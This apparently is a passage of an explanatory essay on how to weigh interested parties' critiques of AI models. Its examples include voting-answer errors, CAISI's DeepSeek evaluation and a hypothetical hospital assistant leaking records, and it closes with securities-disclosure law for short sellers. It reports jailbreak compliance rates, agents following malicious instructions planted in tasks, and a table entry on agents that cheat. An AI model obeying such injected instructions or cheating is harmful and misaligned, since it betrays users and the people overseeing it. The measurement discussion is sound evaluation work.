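Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

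A nonprofit like this one has no product to sell, but alarming results may bring it donations and attention. Its claim was unusually easy to check, because election offices publish the correct answers.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. If so, the result would be accurate for that interface but misleading about what ordinary voters see. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on Claude's website. That addresses the objection directly and puts the burden of proof back on Anthropic, which could settle the matter by publishing its own results for the same questions. Microsoft did not dispute the finding and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

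The test therefore seems to have found a real fault, and one company says it has acted on it. The harm is still unknown, since nobody has shown how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot. A wrong answer matters a great deal if it names a registration deadline that has already passed, but much less if the voter checks with the election office anyway.

### The US government tests DeepSeek

Governments can be interested critics too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with US models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The department was promoting US technology abroad at the time, so it had an obvious stake in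 the result.

CAISI found that the best US model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That ratio should be read alongside the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%.

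DeepSeek had already conceded part of the point two weeks earlier, when its researchers acknowledged in a *Nature* paper on R1 that attackers could get dangerous content out of the model. Cisco, which sells AI security products, had reported in January that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Since the developer and another tester agree, the claim that the weakness exists looks secure.

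The contrast between countries is less well supported. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, failed to block 96% of the same prompts. CAISI's comparison included an open-weight OpenAI model but no Llama model. Had it included one, the differences might have seemed to depend less on the developers' countries and more on how careful the developers were.

CAISI also ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, but used the leading US models through their developers' services, which can add protections. This is a fair test for a company planning to run DeepSeek's model itself, but a less fair one for someone using DeepSeek's app.

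National interest probably influenced CAISI's measure of propaganda more than its other measures. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did. Someone had to decide which narratives to include and which counted as misleading. Chinese censorship rules make the finding believable, but nobody ran a matching test for misleading US government narratives.

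### What the cases have in common

The table compares each critic's narrower claim with the broader one that made the news.

| Critique | Narrower claim | Broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Culper on Nvidia | Nvidia's chief executive was close to a Megaspeed executive: borne out | Chinese demand supplied over 20% of computing revenue: unresolved |
| Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena | Some developers tested many private versions: confirmed | Private testing badly distorts the ranking: disputed |
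| Shojaee and colleagues on reasoning models | Accuracy collapses on long puzzles: repeated for one puzzle, not for another | The models have fundamental limits on reasoning: overtaken by later models |
| Gray Swan on cheating agents | Some agents cheat far more often than others: not yet repeated | The ranking predicts behaviour in ordinary use: untested |
| Innovating for the Public Good on voting answers | Chatbots gave wrong answers: Microsoft made changes, Anthropic questioned the conditions | Voters came to harm: unknown |
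| CAISI on DeepSeek | The models resist misuse poorly: DeepSeek and Cisco agree | Foreign AI is dangerous to rely on: does not follow from the tests |

Nobody has shown that any of these critics invented data. The disputes were about test conditions, such as which interface the testers used or whether a puzzle had a solution. A reader who checks only whether a critic is lying may therefore miss problems with the test itself. But these cases can't show that fabrication is rare, because fabricated critiques may be less likely to become famous, or may be discredited before anyone writes about them.

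A critic's interest was often easiest to see in the choice of comparison. In the DeepSeek case, the Commerce Department compared Chinese models with American ones. Researchers at Cohere, which was not among the companies the leaderboard favoured, compared those companies with the rest. Both comparisons produced true findings, but a different critic with the same data might have chosen other groups, such as large and small developers in the DeepSeek case.

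Developers' replies had a similar weakness, in that they could be accurate without refuting the accusation. Nvidia gave a number for direct sales when the accusation was about indirect ones, and LMArena explained its publication policy when the complaint was partly about who knew that private testing was available.

The disputes moved forward much faster when outsiders could rerun the work. Other researchers could try the puzzles in Apple's paper themselves, so they found the impossible ones within days. But nearly seven months after Culper's report, nobody outside Nvidia and its customers, and perhaps nobody inside them, can say where all the chips went.

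### How a study could measure accuracy

Six famous cases can't show how often outside critiques are confirmed. A proper study would need to choose its critiques before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could list in advance the places where critiques appear, such as preprint sites, security vendors' blogs, short sellers' websites and government publications. They could then collect every outside critique of the 20 most used AI models published there over a year and draw a random sample from each kind of critic, so that dull and ignored critiques were included too.

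Each claim should be judged separately. Two people who don't know who made the claim would classify it as an existence claim, a severity claim or a forecast, and write down in advance what evidence would confirm or refute it. For Culper's report, they would have had to decide in May what would prove the 20% claim, before November's news made the whole report look prescient.

The researchers would need to work faster than they would in finance, because developers change and withdraw models. They would need to retest each claim within about a month, using the same model version and interface as the critic. For claims that depend on slow evidence, such as court cases, they would check again after one year and after three years.

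Many claims would remain unresolved, and the study should report them separately. Suppose that out of 200 claims, 70 are confirmed, 50 are refuted and 80 are never settled. Then 35% of the claims are confirmed, but anywhere from 35% to 75% could be true. To narrow that range, the researchers could pick 40 of the unsettled claims at random and pay for a thorough investigation of each. If 24 of the 40 were true, the best estimate would be that 48 of the 80 unsettled claims are true, which would bring the share of true claims overall to about 59%. Studies of short sellers have not followed up on unsettled claims in this way.

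A critic's claim may be true of almost every model, so the researchers could also run each test on a similar model that the critic had not accused, much as Appel and Fos did with companies. If the comparison chatbot gives wrong voting advice just as often, the critic has not found a problem specific to the accused one.

The researchers should score severity separately. They could divide any rate a critic reports by the rate found in the retest. For example, if a critic reported that a model leaked documents in 40% of attempts and the retest found 5%, the critic overstated the problem eightfold. Readers could use the average ratio for each kind of critic to judge how much to discount similar critics' claims in future. A hospital or a regulator would probably find this more useful than a single figure for honesty.

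The study would have to be fairly large to compare critics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with confirmation rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent claims needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 50% and 35%, this gives about 166 claims per group. Claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the number needed. With three claims per report and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group would need about 266 claims from roughly 90 reports. Security vendors and academic researchers publish constantly, so this is probably feasible for them. It isn't feasible for short sellers, who may not have published 90 reports about AI companies in total and have not yet tested a model.

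## How to check a critique from an interested party

A hospital that reads an alarming report about its AI model has to judge that report itself, however accurate such reports are on average. It can do so in seven steps. The first four mostly require careful reading, and they help the hospital decide what to test before it pays for any tests.

Suppose the report is by a vendor that sells a filter for AI models, and is about an assistant that hospital staff use to look up patients' records. The vendor says the assistant revealed another patient's confidential details in all 50 trials. It also says that every hospital using the assistant is exposing its patients, that the leak happens because the developer trained the model on real medical records, and that the developer has known about the leak for months.

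### 1. Split the report into separate claims

The vendor has made four claims, about whether the leak exists, how severe it is, why it occurs, and what the developer knew. The 50 trials are evidence that the leak exists and of very little else. A reader who judges the report as a whole may find the accusation of a cover-up more credible because of the number of trials, even though they have nothing to do with it.

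Some critics do part of this checking themselves by separating harmful errors from the rest. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the chatbots' answers were wrong or out of date, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. An election official would probably care more about the smaller figure.

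### 2. Mark what someone can check now

| Claim | Type | Who can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals other patients' details | Existence | Any hospital that runs it |
| Every hospital using it is exposing its patients | Severity | Each hospital, for its own use |
| Training on real records causes the leak | Cause | The developer; a hospital can test other explanations |
| The developer has known for months | Intent | Nobody outside the developer, unless documents or a witness emerge |

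The hospital should keep the intent claim marked as unchecked, even if the other claims hold up. It also shouldn't trust a claim just because it can be checked, since a vendor can make a precise claim expecting that nobody will test it.

The vendor may refuse to publish its prompts (the text it typed into the assistant) because attackers could copy them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* accepts this as a reason to withhold such details from the public, but suggests sharing them securely with the developer or government testing institutes. If the vendor won't show its prompts to anyone, the hospital can't check the existence claim as the vendor made it.

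### 3. Pin down the version, settings and interface

The hospital needs to know the exact version of the model the vendor tested, the settings it used and the date of the tests. It also needs to know whether the vendor tested the finished product or used the API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

The same model can behave differently through an API than through a chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adjusting the API's settings and standing instructions to resemble the chatbot's did not reliably close the gap.

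A model can also do worse through the API than in a consumer chatbot. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that in 2024, Meta's and Google's models answered election questions wrongly through the API, while the companies' consumer chatbots gave unhelpful but not inaccurate answers to the same questions. A hospital therefore can't assume that an API test makes a model look either better or worse.

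Suppose a footnote shows that the vendor tested through the API in August. The hospital runs the finished product, which checks each employee's permissions before opening a record. The vendor's result could be accurate and still not apply to this hospital.

Matching the model's name may not be enough to ensure that a check tests the same version as the critique. Wang and colleagues note that developers don't generally disclose exactly which version answers a given request, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that many updates are unannounced.

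### 4. Check the sample, prompts, grading and comparison

Fifty failures in 50 trials looks like certainty, and the usual textbook formula makes it look more so. For a failure rate *p* measured in *n* trials, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, of

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When *p* is 100%, the part after the ± is zero, so the interval has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval. When every trial fails, the interval's upper end is 100% and its lower end is

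*n* / (*n* + 1.96²) = 50 / 53.84 ≈ 93%

The vendor's result is therefore consistent with any true failure rate from about 93% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in simulated tests with 50 trials, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, contained it only 88% of the time.

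The 93% figure holds only if the 50 trials were independent. If the vendor wrote five prompts and ran each ten times, the results may be little more informative than five trials, and the lower end for five failures in five trials is 57%.

A missing uncertainty interval is not a sign of bad faith, because academics with nothing to sell often leave it out too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

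A larger problem is where the prompts came from, and more trials would not solve it. Suppose the vendor explains, when asked, that it tried 5,000 prompts and kept the 50 that produced a leak. The interval then describes only prompts that someone picked because they work. Hospital staff don't choose their questions that way. The failure rate in ordinary use is

*r* = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

where *s* is the share of ordinary requests that resemble the vendor's prompts, *f* is the failure rate on those requests and *g* is the failure rate on all the others. The vendor measured only *f*. If one request in 10,000 resembles its prompts and no other request causes a leak, the overall rate is about one in 10,000. If 5% of the other requests also cause leaks, the overall rate is about 5%. The 50 trials fit both possibilities equally well, so they say nothing about ordinary use.

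Hand-picked prompts are still useful, because a dishonest employee might search for them too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that serve as an "existence proof" of a fault from attacks that measure how often it occurs. The vendor has a good existence proof but has presented it as a measure of frequency.

The vendor can also select results through its definition of a "trial". Suppose it asked each question 392 times and counted the trial as a failure if any answer leaked. A leak that appears in 1% of answers would show up in 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98% of trials, and the vendor would get 50 failures in 50 trials more than a third of the time.

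The number 392 comes from a real study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. Its researchers reported that their method of bypassing a model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a competing method. But they had picked the most promising of 392 answers for their own method and taken a single answer for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model harmful requests with no special method, and for 83% of them, at least one of 50 answers counted as a success.

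Someone also has to decide which answers count as leaks. Many testers use a second language model for this, because people take a long time to read thousands of answers. Suppose the vendor's grader flags any answer that contains a name and a diagnosis. Language models often invent plausible details, so this grader could flag 50 out of 50 answers as leaks even if none of them disclosed a real patient's information.

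Grading errors distort the results most when real failures are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that applies here as follows. If a grader flags a share *F* of all answers, catches a share *c* of the real leaks and correctly passes a share *h* of the harmless answers, then

true leak rate = (*F* + *h* − 1) / (*c* + *h* − 1)

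Suppose the hospital tries ordinary requests and the grader flags 12% of the answers. If *c* and *h* are both 90%, the true leak rate is 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%, and most of the flags are false alarms. To estimate *c* and *h*, people have to grade a sample of the answers themselves. If they check only 100 harmless answers, their estimate of the grader's 10% false-alarm rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. A false-alarm rate of 12% would account for every flag, so there might be no leaks.

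Real graders can be much less accurate than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels on answers that models gave to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past safeguards. The graders did little better than chance. The test was hard because another automated grader had already flagged every answer as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals, but a vendor's list of failures has often been through the same kind of filter. Using several graders doesn't reliably fix this, since on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

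The vendor's comparison with other models needs checking as well. Suppose it reports that a rival assistant, given the same 50 prompts, leaked nothing. This comparison favors the rival because the vendor chose those prompts for breaking the first assistant. If each assistant leaks on 1% of the 5,000 original prompts, and leaks in one are unrelated to leaks in the other, the rival would probably leak on at most one of the chosen 50, even though both assistants are equally leaky. A fair comparison would use prompts chosen without regard to either model, or put equal effort into attacking both.

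*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same grader for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this may not be enough. In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each one's answers. It still reports a failure rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. Human checks should therefore cover each model separately.

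### 5. Have someone without the critic's interest repeat the test

An independent tester can check for the leak by adding invented patient records to the hospital's database and running the vendor's prompts. Ten prompts are enough, because if the failure rate were 93%, ten in a row without a leak would be practically impossible. If nothing leaks, the tester should also try the API the vendor used before calling the report wrong.

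The invented records make the answers easy to grade. An answer that contains a planted patient's details is a real disclosure, and an answer about a patient who isn't in the database is probably made up. The records also help test the claim about the cause. The developer can't have trained the model on patients the tester invented last week, so if their details leak, the assistant is getting them from the database. The hospital may be able to prevent such leaks by tightening permissions.

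Testing severity takes different prompts and many more of them. The tester should draw them at random from staff's actual requests. If *n* requests produce no leak, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so after 3,000 requests without a leak, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. At a hospital where staff make 3,000 requests a day, there could still be almost three leaks a day.

A successful repetition can mislead if the tester copies the vendor's mistakes along with its method. A test can reproduce the same score while missing much of what it is meant to measure, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing. A failed repetition can also mislead, because the developer may have quietly fixed the fault or the vendor may have left a setting out of its report. Asking the vendor to demonstrate one leak on the tester's equipment is worthwhile before treating the failure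 as a refutation.

### 6. Ask what the critic loses if the claim is wrong

The hospital should find out what the vendor would lose by making a false claim, and whether it could profit from the claim before anyone exposed it. In this case, the answers depend mainly on how soon the vendor's customers can cancel and how long the vendor has published under its current name.

These facts help the hospital decide how far to trust statements it can't check, such as the vendor's account of how it chose the prompts, but they don't change what happened when an independent tester planted records. A reader who has already lowered the starting probability because of the vendor's motive shouldn't also discount a test the vendor had no part in.

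### 7. Read the developer's reply with the same suspicion

The developer may have even more at stake than the vendor. Suppose it replies that the vendor sells a filter, that the prompts don't represent ordinary use, and that its own tests found leaks in under 0.1% of conversations. The vendor does sell a filter, but that doesn't affect whether the assistant leaks. In objecting to the prompts, the developer disputes the vendor's claim about severity but doesn't deny that the leak exists. The 0.1% figure would matter a great deal if correct, but the hospital should ask how the developer graded the answers, because a grader that misses real leaks will produce a low figure.

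Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the competitive pressures that shape AI models also shape the tests of them. Among other remedies, they recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. In this example, the vendor gains from a high number and the developer from a low one, so anything they agree on is fairly safe to believe.

Some developers' replies to a critique are more useful than others. In a separate test before the midterms, NPR got four of five chatbots to list candidates a voter might consider, often by telling them that the user was in a hurry. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT, which is plausible but gives a reader nothing to check. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations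 during one week in September. Only the developer could supply that estimate of how common the risky situation is, but outsiders can't verify it. A small share can also still be a lot of conversations. For example, 0.01% of 100 million would be 10,000.

A reply can also be correct about the test even though some users remain at risk. Meta's consumer chatbot did better than its API on election questions in 2024, but other companies build products on the API. Meta's spokesman said those companies should read its guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide specifically mentioned elections, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

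### Turning the test result into a probability

The hospital may want to estimate the probability that the leak exists. It would need to start from how often such critiques of AI models are right, which nobody has measured. As a placeholder, it could use 34%, the share of hedge funds' accusations against companies that later events confirmed. That figure comes from finance, and it counts confirmed accusations rather than true ones.

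The hospital also has to estimate how likely a successful repetition would be if the leak were real and if it were not. Suppose a tester would reproduce a real leak 90% of the time, and would appear to reproduce a nonexistent one 20% of the time, perhaps by copying a bad grader. These are guesses, and the hospital should write them down before it sees the result. If the tester reproduces the leak, Bayes' rule gives

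(0.34 × 0.9) / (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.2) = 0.306 / 0.438 ≈ 70%

and if the tester fails to reproduce it,

(0.34 × 0.1) / (0.34 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.8) = 0.034 / 0.562 ≈ 6%

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Starting probability | After a successful repetition | After a failed repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 34% | 70% | 6% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 95% | 33% |

Two people whose starting estimates are 10% and 80% will still disagree after a successful test. Running a better test would help them more than arguing about where to start. If planted records cut the chance of a false success from 20% to 2%, a success would raise a starting estimate of 34% to 96%, and one of 10% to 83%.

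The hospital can take a cheap precaution before running a test. If restricting the assistant's access to records for a week costs $10,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm if the leak is real, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a leak is above 10%. The restriction is therefore justified at the starting probability of 34%, but not if a failed repetition lowers that to 6%.

None of these probabilities applies to the severity claim. The hospital could be 96% sure that the assistant leaks and still not know whether it leaks once a day or once in ten years.

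### When the source matters

The vendor's interest in selling the remedy is no reason to dismiss the report without these checks, because the vendor would want to sell filters whether or not the leak were real. The strength of the report as evidence depends on how much more likely the vendor would be to publish it if the leak existed than if it didn't. If the vendor would publish 60% of the time with a real leak and 30% of the time without one, the report doubles the odds that the leak is real. If the vendor would publish regardless, the report alone shouldn't change the hospital's estimate in either direction. The hospital shouldn't adjust the 34% again for the vendor's sales motive, since that figure already describes accusations that interested critics chose to publish.

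The source does matter when the hospital has to take something on trust, or act before anyone can run a test. Knowing the source also helps the hospital decide where to look for problems. A vendor that profits from alarm is most likely to have chosen prompts that fail, while a rival developer might have chosen a comparison that favors its own model. The more a critic stands to gain, the stronger the case for paying someone independent to repeat the work.

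The same reasoning applies to research on testing. Chouldechova and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells AI products and could benefit if people distrusted figures on how easily attackers can misuse those products. This is a good reason to ask whether they picked unusually weak studies to criticize, but not to doubt that 1 − 0.99³⁹² is about 98%.

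## What critics should disclose about their interests

A hospital can plant invented records to test whether an AI assistant leaks them, but it has to rely on the critic to disclose who paid for the report and whether the critic has bet on the developer's shares. Securities law has the most developed rules on what someone with such a bet must disclose. In June 2026, a US jury convicted a well-known short seller in a case that has led others to rewrite their disclosures.

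### The US rule against half-truths

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, applies to "any person", not only to companies. Its text, in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, makes it unlawful to state a material fact falsely, or to leave one out if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

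In 2024 the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", where the speaker says nothing at all (Justia, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P*, 2024). The Court described half-truths as statements that give the truth "only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information (Baker and Dikkers, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, 2024). The complaint in the case alleged that the infrastructure company Macquarie had concealed how new limits on ship fuel would affect one of its subsidiaries.

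Suppose a short seller publishes a report about a leaky AI model and plans to buy back all her borrowed shares within the hour. If she writes "we have no position", she is lying. If she writes only "we are short", she may be telling a half-truth, because readers could assume she means to stay short. If she doesn't mention her trading, that may be only a pure omission.

This gives a cautious critic an odd incentive to disclose nothing, since a partial disclosure can get her into trouble that silence could have avoided. Silence isn't completely safe, because other parts of Rule 10b-5 prohibit schemes to defraud, and a recommendation can imply something about the author's own trading. But a rule that requires disclosure would work much better than a rule against half-truths.

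### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left published investment commentary as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On 1 June 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of one count of running a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four other counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he made at least $21 million from the scheme between March 2018 and October 2023 (*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*).

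The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* describes how Left took a position in a company before commenting on it, often using cheap options that would expire within five days. He also entered limit orders (instructions to trade automatically once a share reaches a chosen price) so that he could close the position soon after he published.

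One of the clearest examples involved praise. In November 2018 Left bought Nvidia call options that expired three days later. He then tweeted "Citron buys $NVDA" and predicted that the shares, trading at about $143.64, would reach $165 before they reached $120. Less than two hours later, when the shares had risen to about $150 to $151, only about a third of the way to his target, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. People who praise an AI model may therefore have as much to disclose as people who attack it.

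Prosecutors also accused Left of making false statements about his trading. In January 2019 he called the streaming company Roku "uninvestible" and said he was watching its shares "from the side", although he had a short position that earned him $700,000 that day, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026). On another occasion he told CNBC that he had covered a "small size" of a position when he had already closed most of it.

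The indictment also alleged that Left concealed payments from a hedge fund by fabricating invoices and routing money through a third party, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*. Hiding such a tie may be worse for readers than hiding a bet. Even a reader who knows that Citron is short and allows for it will count one opinion twice if they think Citron and a hedge fund reached it independently.

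The government did not need to show that Left's research was wrong. In earlier cases, prosecutors typically accused traders of lying about the companies themselves, according to Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues (2026) in *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary*. Regulators went on to pursue some of Left's targets for fraud, according to law firm Fenwick's client note, *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*. Prosecutors did argue that Left didn't always believe his own comments, so his sincerity was at issue as well as his trading.

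An earlier case against Left shows why trading may be easier to police than research. In 2012 he accused the Chinese property developer Evergrande of being insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal ruled in 2016 that his claims were false or misleading and banned him from trading there for five years. In 2021 Evergrande could not pay its debts. That makes the tribunal's verdict look much less certain, though it doesn't prove that Evergrande was insolvent in 2012. By contrast, his broker's records can show whether Left sold his Nvidia options within two hours.

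### "May trade" and "will trade"

Andrew Left's disclaimer said that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that he should have written that he *would* trade, because he already knew he would. The jury asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial, according to Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of it and spoke to Institutional Investor for *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

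Saying that the author "may" trade is accurate if she hasn't decided what to do. It is misleading if she has already placed the orders, because a reader might think she will probably hold her position for months. Her plans can be partly checked, since limit orders and option expiry dates record what she intended before she published. If she bought long-dated options and sold them after a sudden price move, it would be much harder to prove that she had always intended to sell then.

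A short seller's exit matters to readers because she closes her position by buying shares, often from people who are selling because of her report. If she says the shares are worth $50 but has standing orders to buy at $93, she plans to pay nearly twice what she has told the sellers the shares are worth. She may have good reasons, such as limited capital or fear of a rebound, but the sellers would probably want to know about those orders.

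Short sellers began strengthening their disclaimers in August 2024, soon after Left's indictment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Short Seller Andrew Left Previews Defense in Skirmish Over 3000 Extra Words* (2024). Carson Block's firm, Muddy Waters, used to say that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication. It has added "possibly all", and Block calls the new wording the "Left Disclosure". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of the stock just before publishing and would buy lots and lots back just afterwards.

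These statements improve on "may", and Culper Research used similar wording in its report on Nvidia. But if every short seller prints the same warning, readers can't use it to tell someone who covers within an hour from someone who holds for six months. The phrase "possibly all" also fits almost any plan. A critic could say more without publishing her exact orders, which other traders might exploit. For example, "we intend to close at least three quarters of this position within three trading days" gives readers an amount and a deadline, and regulators can later compare it with her trades.

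### Block's objection and the free-speech objection

Block objects to the judge's jury instructions, which he says told jurors to consider whether Left, when he tweeted that he was long or short, should have disclosed that he intended to close the position. Block thinks the idea comes from *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case about companies that give opinions in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. He told Institutional Investor that Citron has filed no registration statement and "owes no fiduciary duties to FinTwit" (people who discuss finance on Twitter).

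Block closes his short positions quickly, so he has a stake in the answer. Not having issued the shares seems a weak defence for Citron, because Rule 10b-5 applies to any person. In the SEC's separate civil suit against Left, Judge Sherilyn Peace Garnett accepted in April 2025 that people who announce their positions for investors to follow "have a duty to tell the whole truth", as Stempel reported for Reuters. She was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and had to assume that the facts alleged by the SEC were correct.

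Block's objection is more persuasive as a point about what "I am short" means. The phrase describes the author's current position, and many professional investors would not take it as a promise to remain short next week. Whether it misleads depends on the audience and on what else the author says. Readers are more likely to expect her to stay short if she gives a target price far below the market price.

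Left's lawyers also argued that punishing him for not revealing his plans amounts to compelled speech. They said the First Amendment therefore required the government to meet strict scrutiny, which demands a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. They added that his readers had lost only information, because they received the shares they bought or the money for those they sold. The trial court rejected these arguments, according to Fenwick.

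A duty to disclose burdens speech less than a ban, since a critic who complies can still publish every accusation. But a critic who gets the wording wrong may go to prison, and the rule is vague. In 2025 Left petitioned the SEC to say whether someone who recommends a share must wait a certain number of days, or for a certain price, before selling it. Under the prosecution's theory, that person apparently need not wait if they disclose what they will do. Dorsey suspects that the government simply dislikes the practice of publishing and then quickly closing the position, in which case an honest disclosure might not be enough.

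Most short sellers can respond to the verdict by changing a paragraph of small print, so Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, may have been too pessimistic when he told Bloomberg that it would scare them "into silence". The effect on their funding could be more serious. Some institutions that invest in short sellers' funds are waiting to see whether the conviction survives an appeal before deciding whether to keep investing.

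Judge Virginia Phillips set a sentencing hearing for 31 August 2026. The scheme count carries a maximum of 25 years in prison and each of the others up to 20, though Bloomberg notes that defendants often receive less. Left said he would appeal, according to Semafor's *Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*. His lawyer also asked for a mistrial because the jury had filled in an outdated form, finding him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that wasn't part of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026).

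### What European and US rules require

EU law goes beyond prohibiting half-truths. Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present the information objectively and to disclose their interests. Under Article 12, a person commits market manipulation if they take a position in a financial instrument, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict. A short seller in Paris who publishes a critique therefore can't avoid liability by staying silent about her position.

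EU standards require anyone publishing an investment recommendation to separate facts from opinions and estimates. Professional recommenders must also state whether they have a net long or short position above 0.5% of the company's share capital, and list their recommendations from the previous 12 months. A similar list would be useful in critiques of AI because it would make it harder for critics to advertise only the accusations that proved right. The 0.5% threshold is less suitable, because at a company worth $100 billion it equals $500 million, and a critic with a $5 million bet has plenty to gain.

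Article 20 may also miss some critiques of AI models. It covers opinions about the value of a company's shares and other explicit or implicit investment advice. It might not cover a technical report that describes a leak without mentioning the shares, even if the report's author had sold them short.

Readers would learn even less about a particular critic from US rules on short positions. Rule 13f-2, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires large investment managers to report their short positions to the agency each month. For most listed companies, they must report once their average position reaches $10 million or 2.5% of the shares. The SEC would publish only totals for each company, without the managers' names. In August 2025, a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the SEC for more work on its economic effects, and in December the SEC postponed compliance until January 2028.

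In February 2020, a group of law professors including John Coffee and Joshua Mitts had petitioned the SEC for something more useful. They wanted short sellers who reveal a position to update the disclosure promptly when it stops being accurate. They also wanted the SEC to say that closing a position quickly after publishing a report can be fraud if the short seller didn't disclose the plan to do so. The case against Left achieved much of the second request without a new rule.

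Some people would go further and make short sellers hold their positions for a minimum period. The usual objection is that this would invite short squeezes, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy, and their buying pushes the price up further. Suppose other traders know that a critic with a $10 million short position can't close it for 30 days. They can buy the shares, drive the price from $100 to $140 and leave her with a $4 million loss and a broker demanding more cash.

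In January 2021, small investors drove up the shares of the video game retailer GameStop, which Left had sold short. He covered most of his position at around $90 a share, a loss of about 100%. Within days the shares closed above $340, so a rule that forced him to hold his position could have cost him several times as much.

A regulator could reduce the risk by restricting only profitable exits and letting short sellers cover at a loss. Squeezes could still happen, but nobody would be trapped in one. Even so, a holding period of a few days would do little to reward honesty, because it takes months for the share prices of rightly and falsely accused companies to diverge. Disclosing the exit plan avoids both problems. It won't make a critic honest, but it helps readers avoid mistaking her bet for a sign of long-term confidence.

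### Does disclosure discourage short sellers?

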